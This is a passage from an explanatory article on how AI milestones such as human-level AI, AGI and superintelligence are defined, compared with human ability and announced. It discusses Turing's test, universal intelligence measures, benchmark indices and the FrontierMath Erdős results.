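# How AI capability milestones such as human-level and general intelligence are named, measured against people and announced

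## What a capability milestone is and where the names came from

A capability milestone is a named level of ability in artificial intelligence (AI) that people forecast, test for and eventually declare reached. Most of the names are defined relative to human ability. Human-level AI matches people across a stated range of tasks, artificial general intelligence (AGI) has broad ability that equals or exceeds that of people, and superintelligence far exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive work. Definitions of all three vary in their details, and there is no agreed test for AGI.

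Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, imagines someone trying out a system that a company has announced as "human-level". The user asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company replies that most people cannot do these things either, so the system is what it said it was. The user has no good answer, because the announcement did not specify which tasks the system can do, which people it matches, what threshold counts as a match, under what conditions the comparison holds, or whose evidence supports the claim.

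AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, worked through several of these gaps. The tasks usually include all of a person's economically valuable skills, though people sometimes mean a narrower set, such as the ability to do AI research. The threshold is harder to set. If machines replaced every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply, they would have taken over the trade without matching the people in it. But if a machine counts as matching people whenever buyers prefer it, many existing machines already qualify, which is not what people mean by human-level. Among the conditions, cost makes a large difference. A system that does one person's work for ten billion dollars a year could matter a great deal to someone worried about what it might do, even if it hardly matters to someone asking whether it will take jobs.

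The choice of people matters just as much. All adults, educated adults and practising specialists are different reference populations (the groups a system is compared with), and a system can match one and fall well short of another. The developer often makes the announcement and may also have chosen and run the tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes that an independent third party audit both the tasks and the results.

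Forecasts, contracts, safety rules and public debate all depend on these names. Surveys of AI experts in 2016 and 2022 asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which AI Impacts quotes as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A forecaster who pictures something weaker will give an earlier date. METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites two different definitions. One, from the 2018 charter of the company OpenAI, is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The other is based on 100 billion dollars in profits, and Microsoft and OpenAI have adopted it, according to press reports. A firm could meet either one without the other, so a contract has to specify which applies. A safety rule that requires stronger safeguards at a named level is also hard to apply if nobody can tell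 when a system has reached that level. In public debate, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, the word AGI has steered trillions of dollars of investment and fed fears of displacement while its meaning shifted.

### The origins of the main names

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), the best-known early proposal, came closer to specifying all five parts than most later ones. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator in a separate room sends typed questions to a man and a woman and has to say which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The threshold in this version is a human error rate, which someone would first have to measure by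 running the game with people.

Turing's forecast used a fixed number instead. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. Blind guessing gives 50 per cent, so a machine could meet the forecast even if the interrogator did noticeably better than chance.

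Turing also saw that the game was unequal, since a man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. In one of the paper's sample exchanges, the answer to an addition sum comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100, as a person's might be. Turing called the objection very strong but set it aside because it would not matter if a machine could play well anyway. METR cites a March 2025 paper by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The argument over AGI continued because seeming human in conversation is a much smaller achievement than doing the work that later definitions list.

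The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off a new arms race. By AGI he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in almost any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. Burnell and colleagues, quoting this definition in 2026, leave out the words "industrial or military", which makes it seem to cover a wider range of tasks than Gubrud's wording does. Gubrud also thought that equalling human intelligence would probably mean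 surpassing it, because a machine would not tire and manufacturers could copy it without a twenty-year education.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher now at Google DeepMind, coined the same phrase a few years later without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, that he knew the title was too controversial and emailed friends for a better one, and that Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, say 2001. The rival phrase "strong AI" already named a philosophical thesis about whether machines have minds. The new phrase also recalled the g factor, the psychologists' term for general intelligence.

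Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, then gave the name to a body of research that had none. Burnell and colleagues quote the book's definition of AGI as systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems and can learn to solve new ones. This definition does not mention people. Goertzel still holds that view of AGI, and told Musser in 2026 that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

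Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, instead tied the milestone to paid work. His 2005 article, which Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes at length, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs pass when they can perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. His sample jobs included computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor, and he suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably. He reminded colleagues who might find this too difficult that humans do all of those things. Another passage of the article, quoted in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), is less strict and requires only that machines could automate "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay".

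At a workshop in Tennessee in 2009, Adams and colleagues tried to draw a roadmap to human-level AGI. They had neither a well-defined starting point nor a common target, so they adopted the course of human development from birth to adulthood as a pragmatic goal and placed their test scenarios along it as milestones.

The table sets these definitions against the five parts of a milestone claim.

| Name | Tasks | People | Threshold | Conditions | Evidence |
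|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game, as Turing forecast it (1950) | Conversation on almost any subject | A human rival; an average interrogator as judge | Correct identification no more than 70% of the time | Typed messages, five minutes | Statistics from a number of interrogators |
| AGI, Gubrud (1997) | Industrial and military operations | "The human brain" | Rivals or surpasses it | Not stated | Not stated |
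| AGI, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) | A variety of complex problems, including new ones | None | A "reasonable degree" | A variety of contexts | Not stated |
| Employment test, Nilsson (2005) | Paid jobs | Those who ordinarily do them | Acceptable performance | Not stated | Not stated |
| HLMI (surveys of 2016 and 2022) | Every task, except where being human is itself the advantage | Human workers | Better and more cheaply | Unaided; feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it | Not stated |

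Only Turing mentioned evidence, and he did so in passing. The other authors were describing a goal or wording a survey question, so they did not need to say who would judge success.

The meaning of "general" is also disputed. Goertzel conceded that no real intelligence is totally general. Yampolskiy goes much further, counting an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, a standard he says people fail. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If a surgeon scrambled the million fibres of a baby's optic nerve into a fixed random order, the child would never learn to see as well as other people, although nothing in the signal would be missing. Yampolskiy concludes that human-level AI falls short of AGI and that AGI is the same thing as superintelligence. This follows from his definition, but the definition is open to challenge. It covers every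 learnable task, so a tester has no list to work from, and it is far stronger than what Gubrud or Nilsson asked for.

"Superintelligence" began as a theoretical term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, as Yampolskiy summarizes it, distinguished a mind like a human one but faster, a mind that works like a large group of people, and a mind that can do what people cannot. The word has since entered official and commercial use, and its meaning has merged with that of AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, treats the two terms as synonyms for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence or something like consciousness.

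Musser objects to the merger on the grounds that generality and level are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general even though they were barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued on this basis in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. So when OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its new model Astra might be AGI or close to it, some could respond that AGI already existed and others that the claim was premature.

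### Jaggedness

Both camps can find support in the same system, because AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. This unevenness is usually called jaggedness. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Yampolskiy quotes, described it before the word was used for it. He pictured human competence as a landscape with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. Computer performance was a flood rising over it. In this picture, much of the unevenness comes from people, who are strong at tasks that long mattered for survival and weak at tasks far removed from it.

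The systems of 2026 are still jagged. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it works faster than he does but does nothing he could not do on his own and lacks a creative spark. That is one user's impression, but Burnell and colleagues give examples that do not depend on taste. Language models do remarkable things with text but still have trouble with spelling, because they receive text in chunks instead of letters. Some systems generate images directly, which no person can do. Yet many systems learn only during training or from their current input, whereas a new employee still uses in March what she learned in January.

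To give such a system a single level, someone has to decide how to combine its abilities. Averaging them can hide a disabling weakness behind a great strength. Requiring the system to be at least as good as a person at every skill avoids this, but AI Impacts points out that the first machine to qualify will then be far better than people at many skills and will look "very super-human". It may also have large effects long before it qualifies. A looser standard, that the system be worth as much as a person, would include existing machines such as microscopes, because companies already pay more for some machines than for an employee.

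A test score is better evidence of a person's other abilities than of an AI system's. Adams and colleagues note that a person's performance in one domain is somewhat correlated with performance in others, which led Charles Spearman to propose the g factor in 1904. By contrast, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not apply that skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. Burnell and colleagues would replace the single level with a cognitive profile, which gives a system's position relative to people on each of ten abilities.

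### Four terms from testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A human baseline is the measured performance of a particular sample of people on the same tasks. A harness is the software around a model that passes it inputs, stores its notes and gives it tools during a test. Saturation occurs when top scores are so high that a benchmark no longer separates systems.

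School and professional examinations offer a ready-made benchmark and human baseline. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that their results can mislead when applied to AI, because examiners designed them to tell people apart or to judge a human candidate's fitness. A bar examination does not check whether the candidate can remember a client from one day to the next, because any human candidate can.

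Burnell and colleagues admit that the intelligence a tester attributes to a model depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They would still test the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its components and outsiders may be unable to separate them. But tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical memory, the test measures how well it searches. At the very least, the people in the baseline should have the same tools.

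Saturation shows that systems have mastered the tasks included in a benchmark, but it is easy to mistake for the milestone itself. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing benchmarks' coverage of attention, learning, social cognition, and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of and control over its own thinking.

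## Choosing what to compare with: people, other machines or an absolute scale

When James Watt sold steam engines, he rated them by the number of horses they could replace, so a mill owner who kept eight horses knew what size of engine to order. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating AI systems on scales based on human ability and gives horsepower as a precedent, citing a 2019 work by co-author José Hernández-Orallo. Such scales are appealing because companies buy AI systems largely to do work that people do now, and every reader has some idea of what a person can do.

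A unit can be useful without being fundamental. Romero and colleagues point out that many scales rest on agreement. The metre began as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and temperature scales used the freezing and boiling of water because everyone knew what those were. In principle, researchers could agree on a human reference for reasoning or memory in the same way.

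The analogy with horsepower breaks down because intelligence has no unit like the foot-pound. Watt fixed one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds of work a minute, which anyone can check with a weight, a rope and a clock. After that, differences in strength between horses did not matter, and a 500-horsepower engine was exactly fifty times as powerful as a ten-horsepower one. A claim that an AI system is human-level still depends on which people were tested, and "fifty times human" has no agreed meaning. Power is also a single quantity, whereas an AI system's abilities vary widely from task to task.

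AI testers usually use people to set both the level that counts as success and the list of tasks, because they pick things that people do. Watt used the horse only as a unit, since mill owners already knew what they wanted turned. The level and the tasks are separate choices, and someone can accept a human reference for one and reject it for the other.

### The case for people

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that the tasks used to measure intelligence have to come from human life. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that any two methods of solving optimisation problems do equally well on average over every possible problem. A method does better than chance only if it suits the problems it meets. Our universe does not produce every possible problem equally often, so the theorem does not rule out a kind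 of intelligence that could handle everything that matters here. Chollet argues that human intelligence is not of that kind.

The argument is based on a comparison with physical fitness. If researchers tested many people on tasks such as sprinting, swimming and sit-ups, the results would correlate, and they could extract a general fitness factor much like the psychologists' g. Even a very fit person could not handle every physical task, since people cannot survive on the surface of Venus or in most of the rest of the universe. Human thinking has similar limits. People can easily find a nearly optimal shortest route through a small number of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They are good at packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four.

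Chollet concludes that generality is a matter of degree and only has meaning relative to some range of tasks. He argues that any choice of range is subjective, and that the range relevant to people is the only one researchers can meaningfully assess "at this time". That qualifier limits the claim to what testers can currently do and leaves room for other ranges later. The argument also supports only the use of human tasks, not the use of human scores as the standard for machines. A tester could rank machines on a hundred human tasks without testing any people.

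Chollet argues that a fair comparison with people has to look at how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills, starting from roughly the knowledge that people start with. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have the general ability needed to learn it. A program's skill isn't evidence of that ability, because its developers can "buy" the skill with built-in knowledge or more training data. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that stores a good move for each situation in a dense sample from a video game and, in a new situation, uses the move for the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game while having almost no ability to generalise.

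Chollet's ARC puzzles, of which ARC-AGI-3 is a recent version, follow this plan. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper on how to settle claims about AGI, describes their reference point as an ordinary person facing a new puzzle. The puzzle's novelty makes it hard for a developer to pass by accumulating training data. The paper also warns that the puzzles may measure a knack for one kind of puzzle.

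Romero and colleagues say that comparisons with people are critical for working out when AI can automate human tasks, and for informing policymakers and the public about risks. These comparisons would be of little use if what people find hard were unrelated to what machines find hard. They cite a 2024 study that found a relationship on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where AI systems, like people, failed more often as the items got harder. That supports a shared scale of difficulty for those tasks, but it is weaker support for one that covers everything an AI system does, given how many exceptions jaggedness produces.

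### The case against

Yampolskiy agrees with Chollet that people are specialised, and quotes the same passages about four-dimensional puzzles and longest routes, but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if human ability covers only a small part of what is learnable, using a test built from human tasks is like a drunkard searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He also quotes LeCun, who thinks people believe they are general only because they are general over the things they can apprehend.

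Some AI systems already have abilities that a test made of human tasks would leave out. Yampolskiy lists narrow systems that estimate what a speaker's face looks like from a recording, recover passwords from the sound of typing, and predict sex, age and smoking status from a photograph of the retina. A system could gain all of these abilities without its score on such a test changing.

Chollet accepts that forms of intelligence very different from ours could exist and have value, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a tester can measure them. The retina example suggests that this is sometimes possible. Researchers could compare the system's answers with the patients' real ages, so they did not need a person who could read age from a retina. Whenever the right answer is on record, a tester can measure an ability that no person has. But someone first has to think to look for that ability,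 so Yampolskiy's objection still applies to abilities nobody has thought of.

Yampolskiy writes that an AI system can be dangerous without being general, as long as it is superior to people in a few strategic domains. A system that can recover passwords from typing sounds is a security problem even if it cannot do everyday tasks such as following a recipe. A safety rule that applies only once AI reaches human-level performance in every domain could therefore take effect too late. But "superior to humans" is still a comparison with people, though a narrower one. The argument counts against using the whole range of human ability as the trigger, but it leaves room for comparison with specific groups, such as professional burglars or intelligence analysts.

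Davis's warning about giving machines exams meant for people also applies to games and IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, complain that the public treats chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as AI milestones, although neither is suitable for evaluating machine intelligence. Dowe and a colleague had already shown in 2003 that a relatively simple program could score well on IQ tests, even though these look more general than either game.

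### An absolute scale

A measure could avoid all of this by leaving people out of the choice of both tasks and levels. The best-known attempt is by Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal definition distilled from some 70 earlier ones: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It then expresses each part of that definition mathematically.

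They treat every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. In each round the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one example the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will come up heads. If the guess is correct, the agent wins both coins. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually detects this and changes its guess. Almost any game, job or exam fits this format, and it works without language, so the agent does not have to understand instructions.

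The agent's universal intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
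- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
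- $\Upsilon$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the final score.

An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Full marks in the simpler environment therefore count 1,024 times as much.

The weights have to differ because equal weights on infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They note that IQ tests already rely on this principle. A candidate who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper on decisions made with incomplete data, endorses the link between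 intelligence and decision-making in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, there is no particular reason to use these weights in the formula.

The formula ranks machines in a way that many people would find sensible. Deep Blue, the chess computer, earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and very little anywhere else, so its score is very low. A crude learning program that only records which action has earned a reward after each observation scores higher, because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. But it fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for doing the opposite of what it did last time, because it does not record its own previous action. A version with a slightly longer memory succeeds there and ranks above it. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that weighs every possible environment and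 always picks the action with the highest expected reward.

Nobody can calculate any of these scores exactly. Proving that a description is the shortest one requires knowing what every shorter program does, and no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. $K$ is therefore not computable, and neither is AIXI. Legg and Hutter say they are offering a definition rather than a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence: nobody can fully verify that a sequence is random, but statisticians can still check it for many kinds of pattern.

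The scale is also not fully absolute. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so someone must first choose a "reference machine" to run the programs. Legg and Hutter argue that this choice hardly matters, because translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits. But the weights are exponential, so just 20 extra bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum with an unfortunate choice of machine, and that any computable strategy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable one.

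Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, made that choice and built a working test. They used a tiny programming language with eight symbols, generated programs at random, treated each program as an environment and averaged the agent's total reward over the sample:

$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}_{p_i}^{\pi}$$

Here $p_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ sampled programs, and $\hat{V}$ is the reward from a single trial. The formula no longer needs explicit weights because random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so simple environments already turn up more often. The test discards programs that run too long, including those that never stop. Legg and Veness admit that no reference machine is the natural one. A simple language favours small logical puzzles like those in IQ tests. They suggest that a complex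 language should resemble the real world, so that each challenge comes up about as often as it does in reality. This would make the test more useful, but people would again be choosing the tasks.

#### When people took the test

It was unclear where people would rank on such a scale. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is devoted to processing signals from the senses. Yampolskiy argues that the AI of 2020, at least with its many separate skills combined in one agent, was already smarter than any individual person when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

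In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave real people a simplified test from the same family. The player moves around a network of three to nine cells. Two other characters, called Good and Evil, move through the same cells in a repeating pattern. Good leaves positive rewards and Evil leaves negative ones, and the player has to work out which is which. Scores run from -1 to 1, and a player who moves at random scores 0 on average.

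Twenty people from a university department, all doctoral students or staff, played seven rounds each, making 350 moves in total. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because an image such as a skull could have given Evil away. The researchers gave the same test to Q-learning, a standard program that learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506), and neither did significantly better at any size of network. Both did worse as the patterns of Good and Evil became more complex.

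Insa-Cabrera and colleagues said they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they inferred that the test was not general enough rather than that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university lecturer. The set-up may explain some of the result, because they had tuned Q-learning's settings for this kind of environment by trying 400 combinations, and twenty people are too few to detect a modest difference. But they mainly blamed the weighting, which makes very simple patterns common and leaves no room for rich interaction. They thought a better set of environments would give more weight to building on earlier knowledge and to dealing with others. The anYnt project, under which the same group worked, lists a 2011 companion paper that proposes a more realistic "Darwin-Wallace distribution" of environments.

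This reaction is reasonable. The researchers' test had a mathematical basis and no human tasks, but they still judged it by whether it placed people above a simple program, and they blamed the test when it did not. People will remain the check on any scale meant to do without them as long as they are the clearest example of intelligence anyone has.

### Other machines and animals

A more modest way to avoid a human reference is to compare AI systems with each other. Chess players have done something like this for decades with the Elo system, which predicts the result of a game from the difference between two ratings. A player rated $R_A$ should score, on average,

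$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

points per game against a player rated $R_B$, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 200 points predicts a score of about 0.76. After each game, both ratings move towards the values that would have predicted the result better. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction. A group of chess programs that play only each other can therefore have a perfectly good ranking without any person being involved. The ranking will not show how the programs compare with a grandmaster until some of them play people or play programs that have done so, and it says nothing about any skill except chess.

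The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies a similar idea to general-purpose models. Epoch AI says that single benchmarks saturate within one to three years, so none can track progress for long. The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks by estimating the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which works because models take overlapping sets of tests. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 78 per cent on a mock version of a US school mathematics competition but only 19 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. When enough models show similar gaps, the calculation assigns FrontierMath a higher difficulty. This makes it possible to compare an old model that took only easy tests with a new one that took only hard tests.

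The scale is defined by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model is scored relative to these two. Epoch AI says that absolute values are meaningless by themselves. A rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but no value on the scale represents an average adult, a professional or the point at which a model could do someone's job.

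The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, sorts these benchmarks into five clusters: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (in which a model acts over many steps), knowledge and writing. An ability that none of these tests requires cannot raise a model's score directly. Epoch AI also publishes indices for single fields. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model scores higher on the mathematics index than on the general one when it does better on mathematics benchmarks than on the rest. Some evidence suggests that the broad picture does not depend on Epoch's formula alone. When *Frontier Lag* replaced ECI with a rival index, its first two findings kept the same direction, although the rival index covered only 55 per cent of the papers.

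Romero and colleagues object that a population of models is a very volatile reference because models change so fast. ECI partly avoids this problem by fixing its scale to two named models, so a model from 2024 does not rate as less capable just because a better one has come out. The objection applies more strongly to statements such as "above the average model", which can stop being true in a few months. A percentile among adults changes far more slowly.

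Under the same method, a group of people who took enough of the benchmarks could receive an ECI value, just as a model does. This would give the scale the human reference point it lacks, but it would again raise the questions of which people to test and under what conditions.

AI can also be compared with animals. LeCun, who rejects the term AGI, speaks of rat-level, cat-level and dog-level intelligence. The comparison has some value for skills such as navigating a room, which animals do well without language, but much less for systems whose main strength is text. Animals also do not simply rank below people, since they can do some things that people cannot. And people are poor judges of animal intelligence. Chollet notes that they readily recognise it in tool use, which looks human, but not in octopus camouflage, which is also complex and adaptable.

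### Problems that nobody has solved

The remaining option still uses human tasks but compares the system with what people have already achieved, so researchers don't have to recruit a sample of people to test. If everyone who tried a problem failed to solve it, a system that solves it has done something new. Mathematics suits this approach best because a proof can be checked.

Developers turned to unsolved problems partly because they ran out of harder human tests. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems, school mathematics was still a challenge for AI systems in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 they were solving problems meant to be within reach of only the top human experts. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left many hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. AI companies began to announce solutions, but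 a problem listed as open may already have a solution that the list's owner has not seen. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. It had found existing papers that Bloom did not know about, and Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Even a real solution can be hard to interpret. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives several reasons, adapted from a list of complaints by the mathematician Terence Tao. Companies announce only their successes, so outsiders don't know how many problems they tried. They often do not disclose what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped, and different models do not attempt the same problems. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved were also obscure. They had remained unsolved mainly because hardly anyone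 had tried them, and small changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them.

Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed the conditions in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his site, picking those that seemed most difficult and interesting. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of 300 dollars and 72 hours of working time. Without human help or internet access, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the first results in September. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

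In further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups, Astra solved three more conjectures. One of them, from 1931, was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection adds up to a different total. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of $n$ numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra showed that no such fraction exists. It had already found this disproof in the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it cost 405 dollars. All the attempts together cost over 220,000 dollars in computing, compared with about 20,000 for the official run. On 56 of the other conjectures, 172 attempts produced nothing.

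These results are good evidence that an AI system can settle questions that mathematicians care about without human guidance. They are weaker evidence of how the system compares with mathematicians. The benchmark consists of problems that were unsolved when it began, so the human score started at zero, and Claude Fable 5's matching zero does not show that it is as capable as mathematicians. Astra's 3 per cent does not show that it is more capable, because mathematicians regularly solve other open problems and nobody has given them these 68 with three days and 300 dollars each.

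The percentage also depends heavily on who picked the problems. An earlier project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, ran a proof-searching system on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean and solved nine. That is 2.5 per cent, almost the same as Astra's score, but nobody had selected those problems for difficulty or interest. Astra's 3 per cent is more impressive because Bloom judges that each solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. Interpreting the score therefore still involves a comparison with people, based on an expert's opinion of how hard and important the problems are.

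Requiring a Lean proof removes most doubts about correctness, but it also tests the ability to write proofs in Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in an 18-page argument. Epoch AI reports that the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to rebuild a result that the paper could cite. A model might find a correct proof and still run out of money before writing it in Lean, so the low scores may understate mathematical ability.

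A set of unsolved problems also shrinks as they are solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) results page lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Later models may learn those solutions in training, so testers will have to drop the solved problems and compare models on the rest. The remaining problems will probably be harder, so a later model could score lower on them than an earlier model did on the full list and still be better at mathematics.

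### Which purposes need people

Judging whether AI will take over a job requires comparing it with the people who do that job, including what they cost. A contract or forecast that uses words such as "outperforms humans" also needs a comparison with people. An index value of 150 is not enough for either purpose and means little to most readers, whereas "as good as a newly qualified accountant" gives them some idea of the system's ability even if the accountants are not specified.

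Finding out which of two models is stronger, or whether progress is speeding up, does not require a comparison with people. Human scores may even mislead, because a change in the sample of people would look like a change in the machines. An index such as ECI is better suited to these questions, provided its benchmarks cover the relevant abilities.

Assessing risk can involve both an absolute scale and a comparison with people. A safety rule can be based on whether a system completes a specified dangerous task, with no human score involved. But how much danger the system adds depends on what people could already do without it. It adds less if any competent criminal can already do the task in an afternoon than if only a few specialists can. It is therefore more useful to compare the system with the people who might misuse it than with a sample of average adults.

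A human reference becomes much less informative once systems pass the best people tested. Better people may exist, so the first step should be to look for them. If the system still wins, comparing it with people can no longer distinguish it from an even stronger successor. Chess programs reached this point long ago, and their ratings now come mostly from games against other programs. Romero and colleagues add that a human baseline is tied to one test and loses much of its use when a harder test replaces that one. They propose attaching the human information to the difficulty of the tasks, so that it carries over from one test to the next.

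Past that point, people still matter as judges. A computer can confirm that a Lean proof is valid, but Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* relies on mathematicians to judge how significant a result would be. Research also involves more than solving set problems. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it. No list of undiscovered questions exists for testing a system on this part of research.

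Comparison with people also cannot measure how far a system exceeds the best of them. It can show that the system is better than they are, but that is not enough to call it superintelligent. Measuring the gap requires another scale, and neither the number of unsolved problems the system has solved nor its lead over other models converts into a multiple of human ability.

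## Writing the definition: tasks, people and threshold

A definition that compares AI with people needs a rule for turning test results into a level. The rule has to specify which tasks count, which people provide the comparison, what score is high enough, and how to combine scores on different tasks into one verdict. Definitions of AGI differ on all four, and changing only the method of combining scores can reverse the verdict.

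### How the main definitions assign a level

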